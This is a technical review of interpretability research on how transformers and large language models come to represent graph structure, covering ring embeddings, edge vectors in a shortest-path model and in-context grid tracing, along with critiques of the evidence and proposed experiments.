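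*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* argues that such symmetry can arrange word vectors in a circle, for example those for the names of months.

In that 2026 paper, the probability that two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and this regularity shapes the month vectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry. The analysis starts from a matrix that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The word vectors are assumed to be approximately the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. If its entries depend only on the number of steps between two words around a cycle, the eigenvectors are waves, like those of the six-node ring. In a Wikipedia corpus, the first four principal components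 of the month vectors matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when the months were shuffled.

The theory covers simple word-embedding models, and Storan and colleagues only suggest that it may extend to large language models. It also doesn't imply that every symmetric graph gives a circle. Symmetry makes the patterns waves, but which waves are strongest depends on the data. Months form a circle because their two slowest waves are the strongest.

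### Shared successors and the strength of each wave

A better explanation for the low scores is that learning to predict the next token can make the final-layer vectors equally distant from one another. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model in which training can set each input's final vector freely. They find that inputs that share more possible next tokens get more similar vectors. If every input has a single next token of its own, all the vectors end up equally far apart. One-way chains and rings meet this condition, and the vectors that Reddy and colleagues measured were close to equidistant.

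On a two-way ring, neighbouring nodes share no successors, but nodes two hops apart share the node between them. This favours placing nodes two hops apart, but not neighbours, close together in the final layer. In the ring lattice, neighbours do share successors. If only the number of shared successors mattered and the remaining differences in distance were random, direct calculation gives a score of 0.09 for the two-way ring and 0.35 for the lattice. The reported scores are 0.15 and 0.56, so shared successors explain why the lattice scores higher but not its full score, which probably also reflects some longer-range structure.

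A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different patterns. The adjacency matrix of a one-way ring only moves each node's value to the next node, so it leaves the length of every pattern unchanged, and all its singular values are 1. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) argues that models learn patterns with larger singular values first, although its derivation uses a simplified model with a squared-error loss. Since the singular values of a one-way ring are all equal, this argument also gives no reason to expect a slow wave to stand out.

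With two-way edges the singular values differ, but on the 60-node ring the circle's value (1.99) is almost the same as the zigzag's (2). In the lattice, the circle has a value of 3.95 and the strongest fast pattern only 2.24, because links to second neighbours weaken the zigzag, much as self-edges do. This could explain why two graphs with the same number of symmetries scored so differently.

### Why the two studies disagree

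Noroozizadeh and colleagues used an almost entirely different setup. The table compares their small transformer with the main model of the other study.

| | Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the ring | 15 | 60 |
| Edges | Two-way, with one-way tests | One-way, with two-way tests |
| Layers | 1 | 8 |
| Dimensions | 32 | 128 |
| Vectors examined | Token table | Every layer, including the token table |
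| Input and output tables | Shared | Not reported |
| Starting spread of the token table | 0.02 | Not reported |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Main evidence | Plots and cosine heatmaps | Correlations and distance ratios |

The choice of layer can't explain the conflict, because the eight-layer model's token table scored only 0.03 on the chain and 0.06 on the one-way ring. Depth is also an unlikely cause, at least for chains, since a token table with a single linear layer scored −0.01.

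The effect of edge direction may depend on whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output. In the simplest shared-table model, the formula for the training updates adds the matrix of edges to its transpose, so a one-way ring and a two-way ring give exactly the same edge term. Each edge pulls its two nodes' vectors together. A transformer with a shared table may have a similar tendency, which would help explain why Noroozizadeh and colleagues found maps even with one-way edges. With separate tables, an edge links one node's input vector to another node's output vector, so it doesn't directly pull their input vectors together.

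Edge direction can't be the whole explanation, because the two-way ring still scored only 0.15. The ring's size may also matter. On 15 nodes, the circle's eigenvalue is 1.83 and the next wave's is 1.34, so the circle stands out. On 60 nodes, the two are nearly equal, at 1.99 and 1.96. Reddy and colleagues also trained on a 16-node ring, which scored −0.02, but only with one-way edges.

The starting values and the learning rate are also plausible causes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could produce either a map or a lookup table on the same 15-node ring by changing these settings. A learning rate ten times lower would favour the lookup table, especially if the token vectors started long.

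Finally, the correlation may have missed a structure in the node vectors. Suppose the dot products between the vectors combine all the patterns of the two-way ring, each weighted by the absolute value of its eigenvalue. These vectors would encode the full ring, and a probe could recover the circle from them, but the heavily weighted zigzag patterns would lower their Spearman correlation to about 0.05. The reported 0.15 therefore rules out a clean circle but doesn't show that the model used a lookup table. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their distance-based measures might miss some kinds of organisation.

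The easiest test would be to project the vectors from the two-way 60-node ring onto the ring's eigenvectors and check whether the slow waves and the zigzags are clearly stronger than the rest.

To find the cause, a researcher could start with the 15-node two-way ring and the shared token table that produced a map, then change one setting at a time: 60 nodes, one-way edges, separate tables, a larger starting spread, a lower learning rate and eight layers. The researcher would measure both the eigenvector projections and the Spearman correlation for each run. If separate tables are responsible, zigzags should appear alongside the slow waves as soon as the tables are split. If the starting spread is responsible, the vectors should stay nearly at right angles, with no pattern much stronger than the rest.

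## Edge vectors in a model that predicts shortest paths

The ring and path-star models each memorised one fixed graph. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find shortest paths through a different graph in every prompt. They also reshuffled the node names between prompts. Node 3 might be a hub in one prompt and a dead end in the next, so its row in the token table can't encode its position in the graph.

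They instead found some information about the graph in the edge vectors. They used it to derive a new path-finding algorithm that solves almost as many test questions as the model does. They also argue that the model's own algorithm "can be interpreted completely", which goes well beyond their evidence.

### The prompt and the training graphs

Each prompt lists the graph's edges in random order. Each edge consists of its two nodes followed by an edge marker, which is the same token for every edge. After the edges, the prompt gives a list of the nodes, then the source and the target. The model outputs the path one node at a time, starting with the source. The vocabulary has 16 tokens: ten node names and six markers.

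The graphs come from a list of about 12 million connected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes, no two of which differ only in their node labels. Cohen and colleagues drew about a million training questions from 80 per cent of these graphs and 500,000 test questions from the rest. They spread the questions as evenly as they could over path lengths. This matters because random graphs seldom require a long search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly on questions that needed several steps of look-ahead.

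The main models had two layers, 512 dimensions and one to eight attention heads per layer. Accuracy on the unseen graphs reached 99.42 per cent. The models first learned single-edge paths, then improved on all longer paths at the same time, which suggests that they use one general method for the longer paths. Most of the remaining errors came from questions with many routes just one step longer than the shortest.

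One-layer models failed to learn the task. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give a likely reason in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They prove that, in a similar edge-list format, the size of a one-layer transformer must grow with the square of the number of nodes just to find the single edge leading out of a given node. With two layers, the first layer can copy an edge's start node to the position of its end node, and the second can search for the start node and read off the end node. The proof concerns growing graphs, so it doesn't establish that one layer must fail at ten nodes.

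### Reading a vector for each edge

In the second layer of the four-head model, one head attends mainly to the markers of edges that touch the current node, which is the last node the model has written. On average, those markers received 0.75 of the head's maximum attention, and other edges' markers received 0.03. Another head does the same for edges that touch the target, with averages of 0.87 and 0.04. Cohen and colleagues therefore used the residual stream at each edge marker, after the first layer, as that edge's vector.

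These vectors also depend on the node names. An edge between nodes 1 and 2 has a different vector from an edge in the same place between nodes 7 and 9. To remove this effect, they did the following for each graph:

1. Rename the nodes and reshuffle the edges 100 times, keeping track of which edge is which.
2. Run the model on each version and apply PCA to its edge vectors separately.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of edges in the leading components.
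4. Average each pair's distance over the 100 versions.

If the names 1 and 2 happen to have similar vectors, some edges will look too close together in one version, but over many versions this coincidence affects all parts of the graph alike. Averaging the vectors themselves wouldn't work, because the PCA axes can rotate or flip between versions, which changes the vectors but not the distances between them.

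The averaging also hides a limitation. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the marker of the first edge in the list contains no information about the rest of the graph. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a perfect match with any map of the whole graph, and say that averaging over orderings reduces the problem. But the model has to answer from a single ordering, and distances averaged over a hundred runs may resemble the graph more closely than the distances in any one run.

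### The line graph of a square with a diagonal

We score the edge vectors by comparing them with the line graph, in which edges that share an endpoint are neighbours. For example, a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a diagonal from 1 to 3 has five edges: 12, 23, 34, 14 and 13. Each side shares a corner with two other sides and with the diagonal, so it has three neighbours in the line graph. The diagonal shares a corner with all four sides, so it has four neighbours. The only pairs of edges that are not neighbours are the opposite sides (12 and 34, 23 and 14).

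Cohen and colleagues use the normalised Laplacian, which reduces the influence of nodes with many neighbours. It has 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(d₁d₂) for two neighbours with d₁ and d₂ neighbours each, and 0 elsewhere. Two adjacent sides of the square get −1/√9 = −0.33, and a side and the diagonal get −1/√12 = −0.29:

| | 12 | 23 | 34 | 14 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
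| 23 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 34 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| 14 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.29 |
| 13 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 1.33 and 1.67. One eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is 0.71 on edge 12, −0.71 on edge 34 and 0 elsewhere. The other is 0.71 on edge 23, −0.71 on edge 14 and 0 elsewhere. If we use these two eigenvectors as coordinates, the four sides of the original square become the corners of a new square, and the diagonal becomes its centre. Adjacent sides are 1 apart, opposite sides are 1.41 apart, and the diagonal is 0.71 from every side.

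### How closely the distances match

Cohen and colleagues compared the model's averaged distances with distances in the line graph's spectral embedding, trying every combination of 1 to 20 principal components with 1 to 20 eigenvectors. For the models with one, two and four heads, the best match used four components and four eigenvectors, with an average cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.93 over 10,000 graphs. The best match for the eight-head model used 20 components and seven eigenvectors, with a similarity of 0.83. For the four-head model, they then pooled pairs of edges from 100 graphs and found a Pearson correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances.

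These figures are high, but it is hard to know how high they would be by chance. Unlike a correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average first. On the −1 to 1 scale they used, two unrelated sets of distances that both average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4 would have an expected similarity of 0.61. The figures also come from the best of 400 combinations, and the paper gives no score for shuffled edges or an untrained model.

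A different weakness of the pooled correlation is that it may partly reflect graph size. Every eigenvector has length 1, so its entries get smaller as the number of edges grows. With four eigenvectors, the typical distance between two edges is about 0.94 in a graph with 10 edges and 0.45 in a graph with 40. If the model's distances also shrink as graphs grow, that alone would explain part of the 0.92. Correlating the distances within each graph and then averaging the results would avoid this.

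The map also depends on how many eigenvectors are used. The square with a diagonal has only four eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and using all four places every pair of edges 1.41 apart, so the distances no longer show which edges are close in the graph.

### Spectral Line Navigation

The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues propose, Spectral Line Navigation (SLN), gives every edge coordinates from the k lowest eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. Starting at the source, it repeats these steps until it reaches the target:

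1. Collect the edges that touch the current node and the edges that touch the target.
2. Measure the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
3. Find the closest pair, and move along the current node's edge in that pair.

On the square, take the route from 2 to 4 with k = 2. Edges 12 and 23 touch node 2, and edges 34 and 14 touch node 4:

| | 34 | 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.41 | 1 |
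| 23 | 1 | 1.41 |

Two pairs tie at a distance of 1, and both lead to a shortest path. If SLN picks edges 12 and 14, it moves to node 1. Edge 14 now touches both the current node and the target, so its distance to itself is 0, and SLN follows that edge to node 4.

SLN can't choose a wrong first move on this square, so the six-node ring is a harder test. Its line graph is also a six-node ring, and with k = 2 the edge vectors lie on a circle. From node 0, SLN can move toward node 2 along edge 01 or edge 05. On a circle of radius 1, edge 01 is at distance 1 from edge 12, while edge 05 is at least 1.73 from both edges that touch node 2, so SLN correctly moves to node 1.

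With k = 1, SLN can fail. If the single coordinate is a cosine that peaks at edge 01, the circle collapses onto a line, and edges 05 and 12 have the same coordinate. SLN then moves to node 5 and never reaches node 2, because it always turns back from node 4. With k = 5, all the edges are equally far apart, so the first move is random.

An older spectral method, from *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem* (Steinerberger, 2020), avoids such loops. It removes the target's row and column from the ordinary Laplacian and takes the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which gives one number per remaining node. The path always moves to the neighbour with the smallest number and provably reaches the target, though not always by the shortest route. On the square with target 4, node 2 gets 1.41, nodes 1 and 3 get 1, and the target counts as 0. The method needs a new eigenvector for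 every target, whereas SLN uses one set of coordinates for all questions about a graph.

SLN solved 99.32 per cent of the test set, with k chosen separately for each graph. A single eigenvector was enough for roughly 80 per cent of the graphs, and for the others Cohen and colleagues raised k until SLN found a shortest path, which requires knowing the answer. This inflates the score. If each value of k were an independent guess with a 20 per cent chance of success, trying 20 values would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The values are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but the 80 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with the model's 99.42 per cent.

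### A simpler source for the same distances

An edge marker's vector could resemble the spectral embedding just because the model copies the names of the edge's two endpoints into it. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) saw this copying in a two-layer model trained on directed graphs in almost the same format. In the first layer, each edge marker put nearly all its attention on the edge's two nodes.

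Suppose the node vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each edge's vector is the sum of its two endpoints' vectors. The dot product of two different edge vectors is then 1 if the edges share a node and 0 if they don't, and each edge vector's dot product with itself is 2. The matrix of these dot products is the line graph's adjacency matrix with 2s on the diagonal, so PCA tends to find the same slowly varying patterns as the spectral embedding. On the square with a diagonal, the first two components reproduce the spectral map exactly, up to scale, and account for 83 per cent of the variance. However, the distance between two edge vectors shows only whether the edges share a node, since it is 1.41 if they do and 2 otherwise.

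The architecture also makes it hard for the first layer to do much more than collect each edge's two endpoints. Every edge marker enters that layer with the same vector, because this model encodes position only inside attention. Since that vector doesn't yet contain the edge's own nodes, attention can't use it to select earlier edges that share one of them. Attention can add the two endpoints and some mixture of the earlier tokens to the marker's vector, and the feed-forward block could perhaps extract something global from the result.

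Endpoint copying could explain most of the 0.92 correlation. A researcher could check this without a transformer by building the summed vectors for the same test graphs and scoring them the same way. If the full distances between the model's edge vectors, measured without PCA, keep rising among edges that share no node, the vectors contain information beyond the edges' endpoints.

### What the algorithm's success leaves open

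SLN's success shows that a spectral map of the edges contains enough information to find most shortest paths, but it doesn't show that the model uses such a map. SLN takes its coordinates from an exact eigenvector calculation on the graph and uses nothing from the trained network. Khona and colleagues' check on their navigation model was stronger because they built their simplified algorithm from the model's own node vectors.

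The similar accuracies aren't evidence of a shared method either, because any two accurate methods will agree on nearly every question. Comparing their errors would be more informative. On 500,000 questions, the model makes about 2,900 errors and SLN about 3,400. If the errors were independent, both would fail on only about 20 questions. A much larger overlap would suggest a shared method, but only if it also exceeded the model's overlap with some other imperfect path-finding method, since some questions are hard for any method. When a question has several shortest paths, the model typically gives more than half its probability to one of them, so another test is whether SLN picks the same one.

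The model would also have difficulty comparing individual edges in pairs, as SLN does, because its second layer is the last. In that layer, one head attends to the current node's edges and another to the target's, and each outputs a weighted sum of the edge vectors. Only a feed-forward block follows, and it would have to separate the edges again to find the closest pair. The one-head model also lacks separate heads for the two sets of edges, though it performs well and matches the spectral distances as closely as any of the others.

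Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction. They reasoned that the Laplacian of a line graph with N edges is an N-by-N matrix, so the model should need more than N dimensions. Models with 64 or more dimensions learned the task on 10-node graphs, which have up to 45 edges, while a model with 32 did not. The 32-dimensional model learned it when they capped the graphs at 15 or 25 edges, but not at 35. These results match the prediction, but the prediction doesn't follow from SLN, which needs only k coordinates per edge and usually works with one. Any method that gathers the whole edge list into one vector would also need more dimensions for more edges.

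The model that Zhu and colleagues trained uses its edge markers to search outward from the start, adding the nodes one hop further away at each step. However, it gets an extra pass through the network for every hop. Saparov and colleagues found another method in a six-layer model, where each node's position holds the set of nodes that node can reach, and each layer merges these sets to extend their range. They identified this method by changing attention weights and patching activations, rather than inferring it from a resemblance between distances.

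### An intervention that would separate them

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) intervened on edge vectors in a related task, described in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their prompts list the open connections in a maze, each followed by a semicolon, and first-layer attention heads gather information about the two connected cells at that semicolon. The researchers isolated a feature for each connection and switched it on in mazes where that connection was closed. The model then often produced a route as if the connection were open. In one of their two models this worked in 35 per cent of cases, and switching connections off was less effective than switching them on. This shows that the stored edges affect the path, but not that the distances between their vectors do.

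The most informative test of SLN may be to remove the information in the edge vectors it doesn't use. At each step, SLN compares only edges that touch the current node or the target. On a ring of eight nodes, the path from node 0 to node 3 is shorter through node 1 than through node 7, and SLN would determine this from the coordinates of edges 01, 07, 23 and 34. A researcher could replace the first-layer vectors of the other four edges with an average edge vector, so the second layer can't read them. If the model then chooses between nodes 1 and 7 at random, it isn't running SLN. If it still reliably chooses node 1, the vectors of the four remaining edges must contain information about the parts of the ring between them. The endpoint names alone don't provide that information, because the two pairs of edges share no node.

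If the model passes, the next step is to move the edges on the map:

1. Find the directions that encode each edge's endpoint names, and hold them fixed.
2. In the remaining directions, exchange the positions of edges 01 and 07.
3. Check whether the model now goes to node 7, as SLN predicts.
4. Compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

If holding the endpoint directions fixed leaves nothing that resembles the map, there is nothing to swap, and endpoint copying is the better explanation.

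### Ten nodes

The limit of 10 nodes makes several of these explanations harder to tell apart. No shortest path can exceed nine hops, and there are only 45 possible edges, so a method that would fail on larger graphs can still look general. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in any graph whose longest shortest path is at most 3ᴸ hops. With two layers, this bound is nine hops, the maximum for 10 nodes. That model receives the adjacency matrix directly, so the bound may be lower for a model that must first assemble its edges from a list.

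They also show that a model can have high held-out accuracy without learning a general method. Their two-layer transformers were nearly perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes but failed on almost every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, because they had learned a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. Cohen and colleagues tested on graphs that were absent from training but came from the same list as the training graphs, so their test would not detect a shortcut that works throughout that list.

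Larger graphs would be a harder test of the SLN account. SLN can run on a graph of any size, so it can be used to predict which questions a larger model should get wrong. Training that model may be difficult. Saparov and colleagues found that transformers had more trouble learning to search as graphs grew, and that adding parameters didn't help.

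## A grid of words that a large model picks up from its prompt

The models described so far all learned about graphs by training on graph data. Park and colleagues instead studied Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta with 32 layers and about eight billion weights, which had no special training on graphs. They showed it a graph only through a long list of ordinary words, and its activations for those words came to represent the graph's structure.

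### The graph-tracing task

The best-known version places 16 words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", at random in a four-by-four grid, one per cell. Cells that share a side are neighbours. The prompt lists the words visited by a random walk between neighbouring cells and doesn't mention the grid. Park and colleagues also used a hexagonal lattice and a ring. For the ring, the prompt listed randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk, so the last word of one pair and the first word of the next were usually not neighbours.

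Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. Suppose "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird". If the walk has reached "car" and the model gives "apple" 0.5 and "bird" 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. It would score 1 if it gave all its probability to "apple", so a high score doesn't require the model to have learned every neighbour. In the ICLR Blogposts reproduction of the grid experiment, accuracy reached about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 words.

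Park and colleagues drew the graph by averaging each word's recent activations and plotting the first two principal components of the averages. At layer 26, after 1,400 words, the plot showed a recognisable grid. In earlier layers, the arrangement of the words reflected their ordinary meanings more. For one ring-shaped graph, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

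Two other Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models gave similar pictures, although in the smallest Llama the ring appeared in the second and third components. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that for some combinations of model and graph, the structure formed early and then degraded.

### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues tracked accuracy and Dirichlet energy as the prompt grew, using a grid of 16 words, a ring of 10 and a hexagonal lattice of 30. In each case, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They interpret this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

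The accuracy measure could produce this order by itself. Accuracy is the share of probability that goes to a word's neighbours, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Suppose a word has four neighbours, and their logits exceed those of all other tokens by the same margin. A margin of 6 gives the neighbours about 1 per cent of the probability in total, and a margin of 12 gives them 84 per cent. The model could therefore rank the neighbours first long before its accuracy rises much.

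Some of the early fall in energy may also be unrelated to the graph. Until the prompt is longer than the 50-word averaging window, each new word adds an activation to the averages, so random differences between occurrences cancel out more fully. This brings all the averages closer together, whether or not the words are neighbours. Scoring the same vectors against a shuffled grid would show how much of the fall is specific to the real grid.

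A model could also do this task by copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Park and colleagues estimated how soon this becomes possible. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that the current word has already appeared among the last l words is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For 16 words, this is 96 per cent after only 50 steps. They also calculated a version that requires two earlier appearances. Neither curve matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then much faster, so they concluded that copying doesn't explain the result.

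But on the grid the model was slower than a perfect copier, and on the hexagonal lattices its accuracy was generally below both curves. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not a copier that needs more examples. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, ran the grid task on smaller models and plotted similar curves. They interpret the curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph. Correct predictions of transitions absent from the prompt would be stronger evidence against copying.

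Accuracy began to rise faster at a later point for larger graphs, following a power law. Park and colleagues suggest a comparison with percolation, in which adding random edges between isolated nodes suddenly joins most of them into one large piece. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are small. It also fits the grid poorly because a walk never jumps, so the edges it has crossed always form one connected piece. Separate pieces could suddenly join only if an edge had to appear several times before the model learned it.

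### Weekdays in a new order

The words in these experiments had no obvious order, unlike the days of the week, which language models tend to arrange in a circle. When Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a ring in a different order, the model's predictions at first followed the calendar. Calendar-based predictions soon became less common, and with more examples the model switched to the new order.

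The activations changed less than the predictions did. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, where the energy also fell. The directions with the most variance therefore didn't determine which order the model followed.

Stating the new order as a rule can have a stronger effect. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models prompts such as "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ..." and correlated the distances between the days' vectors with the days' distances in the new order and in the calendar. In a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the calendar. A Qwen model with nine billion weights kept the calendar order, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't form a map of the new order at all.

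These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because David and Fomin measured the activation at the last token of the prompt rather than at the day's name. In the large Gemma model, they still found the calendar order at the day's name, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. A large model may therefore keep the calendar circle at one token while using the new order at another.

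Even the calendar circle may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a weekday's activation around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations at later layers changed little while the moved activation was near a day, and quickly while it was between days. Neither times of day nor uncertainty about the day produced activations between the days. The circle behaved like seven separate states, so a ring in a plot doesn't show that the positions between its nodes represent anything.

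### The energy-minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model in effect searches for an arrangement of the words with low Dirichlet energy, and that the energy falls as the prompt grows. Their theorem on principal components explains why such an arrangement would look like the graph. Each pattern adds its own energy times the square of its strength to the total, so if the strengths have different lower limits, the slowest-varying patterns are strongest in the lowest-energy arrangement.

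On the six-node ring with strengths 3, 2 and 1, assigning the 3 to the constant pattern and the 2 and 1 to the two patterns that form the circle gives a total of 9 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. Moving the 2 to the alternating pattern, whose eigenvalue is 4, would raise the total to 17.

The theorem assumes that the vectors have reached the minimum energy, but the hypothesis is only that the energy falls. The theorem also needs the lower limits on the strengths, because without them the energy is lowest when every vector is zero. It doesn't explain what would impose such limits inside a transformer, or why they should all be different.

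The weekdays are a counterexample to full minimisation. If the new ring joins every second day, the calendar circle is the two-wave pattern on that ring and has an eigenvalue of 2.45, while the new circle has an eigenvalue of 0.75. Full minimisation would put the new circle in the leading components, but the model's leading components still contained the calendar circle.

For unrelated words, each of the first two components closely matched the corresponding eigenvector from the theorem, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice. The ring figures come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues used because the ring was visible there. On a ring or a square grid, the two slowest eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, so a perfect map may be rotated by 45 degrees, which would score only 0.71 on each component. Comparing the plane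 spanned by the two components with the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors would avoid this problem.

### Smoothing at every layer

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) proposes that each attention layer averages a word's vector with those of its neighbours, and that repeating this removes the patterns that change quickly across edges. On this account, low energy is a side effect of the averaging, and the model doesn't need to search for it. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiments.

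They prove this in two stages. The first concerns the length of the prompt. They assume that attention at each position is a mixture of four kinds:

- attention to occurrences of the same word;
- attention to occurrences of its neighbours in the graph;
- attention to all words;
- attention to the first token in the prompt, which often attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content.

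Within each of the first three kinds, a word receives attention in proportion to how often it has appeared. If a word's activations approach a single vector as the prompt grows, with an error proportional to 1/√k at position k, then its activations after the attention step do the same. In a long enough prompt, each word therefore has one vector per layer, regardless of its position.

The second stage follows those vectors from layer to layer. Leaving aside the feed-forward blocks, the new vector of word x is

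z′(x) = a · z(x) + b · (weighted average of z over the neighbours of x) + c.

The share of attention on the same word is a, and the share on its neighbours is b. The vector c is the same for every word, so PCA removes it. If averaging over neighbours multiplies a pattern by λ, the whole layer multiplies it by a + bλ. On the six-node ring, λ is 0.5 for the circle, −0.5 for the two-wave pattern and −1 for the alternating one. The table gives the multiplier per layer for three invented settings.

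| Pattern | a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | The same, with a residual connection | a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.5 |
| Two waves | 0.35 | 1.35 | −0.5 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 |

In the first setting, five layers reduce the two-wave pattern to 5 per cent of its original strength relative to the circle, and the alternating pattern to 0.3 per cent. This weakening of fast patterns relative to slow ones is the bias towards low frequencies. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ratio of fast to slow patterns goes to zero as the prompt length and then the number of layers go to infinity.

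According to the theory, the energy falls without reaching zero because the fast patterns fade but the slow ones, which also have some energy, remain. When Yang and colleagues measured Llama's activations and rescaled them to the same overall size at each layer, the total energy fell across the layers while the energy in the slowest patterns rose.

It also explains more specifically why the edges of the grid are squeezed. A border cell next to a corner has the corner, another border cell and an inner cell as neighbours, and these have two, three and four neighbours of their own. The walk visits them in those proportions, so their weights in the average are 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. The inner cell counts twice as much as the corner, which pulls the border inwards.

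Yang and colleagues predicted that the model would ignore occasional errors in the prompt, since random jumps add mostly fast patterns. To test this, they made the walk jump to a random word 1 per cent of the time. As the prompt grew, the model stopped predicting moves that the grid doesn't allow. A simple copier would probably also pass this test by repeating each word's most common successor. In a walk of 1,400 words on a four-by-four grid, each valid transition appears about 29 times, while most invalid ones never appear.

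### Where a real transformer breaks the assumptions

The basic theory leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Yang and colleagues show that including them raises a by 1 and slows the smoothing. In the table's second setting, the two-wave pattern keeps 37 per cent of its relative strength after five layers, but only about 0.5 per cent after 26.

The residual connection also ensures that no multiplier is negative, so the slow patterns are strongest. Without it, a pattern with a large negative multiplier can count as strong, because the theorem ranks patterns by the absolute value of their multipliers. If attention goes only to neighbours, as in the last setting, the alternating pattern keeps its full strength while the circle's strength halves at every layer. The same can happen on a square grid, which has an alternating pattern like the colours of a chessboard.

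A more serious limitation is that the theory takes the attention weights as given. In a real transformer, these weights depend on the activations, and the heads have to identify neighbouring words from the prompt. The theory describes what happens once the heads attend to the right words, but finding those words is a large part of learning the graph.

Yang and colleagues found that over 72 per cent of the attention weight in Llama went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because attention spread evenly over all the words in a four-by-four grid would already put about 28 per cent of its weight on the same word and its neighbours. Attention to the first token also does no smoothing.

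The ICLR Blogposts article shows that a word's activations form separate clusters depending on the previous word, instead of settling on a single vector. This conflicts with the theory, which requires each activation to contain an average over all the word's neighbours.

The feed-forward blocks must also not strengthen fast patterns more than attention weakens them. A pretrained model may well break this condition when the words already have an order, because its feed-forward blocks can add the calendar circle back at later layers. That would explain why the circle was still the strongest pattern at layer 21.

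Finally, real prompts and networks are finite. An error proportional to 1/√k halves each time the prompt quadruples in length. This could help explain why the grid appears only after a long prompt, as the ICLR Blogposts article suggests, but such steady improvement doesn't explain a sudden rise in accuracy.

### Hidden nodes with four words each

A walk over single words shows every edge many times, which makes copying hard to rule out. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by hiding the nodes. It uses a four-by-four grid in which each node has its own four words. Each time the walk visits a node, the prompt shows only one of that node's words, chosen at random. The model, Gemma-2-27B, has to work out both which words belong together and which groups are neighbours.

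Each hidden edge now stands for 16 pairs of words in each direction, for a total of 768 possible transitions. In a prompt of 2,048 words, each transition appears fewer than three times on average. Hosseini and colleagues also removed some transitions from the prompt completely and then placed them in short test sequences at the end.

Suppose, for example, that "rain" and "river" belong to one node, and "cat" and "dog" to a neighbouring one. The prompt shows "rain" followed by "dog" and "river" followed by "cat", but never "rain" followed by "cat". A model that only repeats what followed "rain" would not predict "cat". A model can predict "cat" after "rain" only if it treats "cat" like "dog", or "rain" like "river".

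The researchers compared the logits of words from neighbouring nodes with those of other words. For the withheld transitions, the gap was 2.2 standard deviations larger than early in the prompt, before the model had seen much of the walk. This is better evidence against exact copying than the accuracy curves. But the neighbours' score may also include words that the prompt did show after the current one. If so, it overstates success on the withheld word, and the logit of that word alone would be a better test.

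The model could predict "cat" correctly without having a map of the hidden grid. Hosseini and colleagues chose words with similar meanings for each node, such as animals or foods. The model already represents "cat" and "dog" as similar, so it could use the earlier appearance of "dog" after "rain" to raise the score of similar words. Assigning unrelated words to each node would remove this shortcut, because the model could then learn which words share a node only from the walk.

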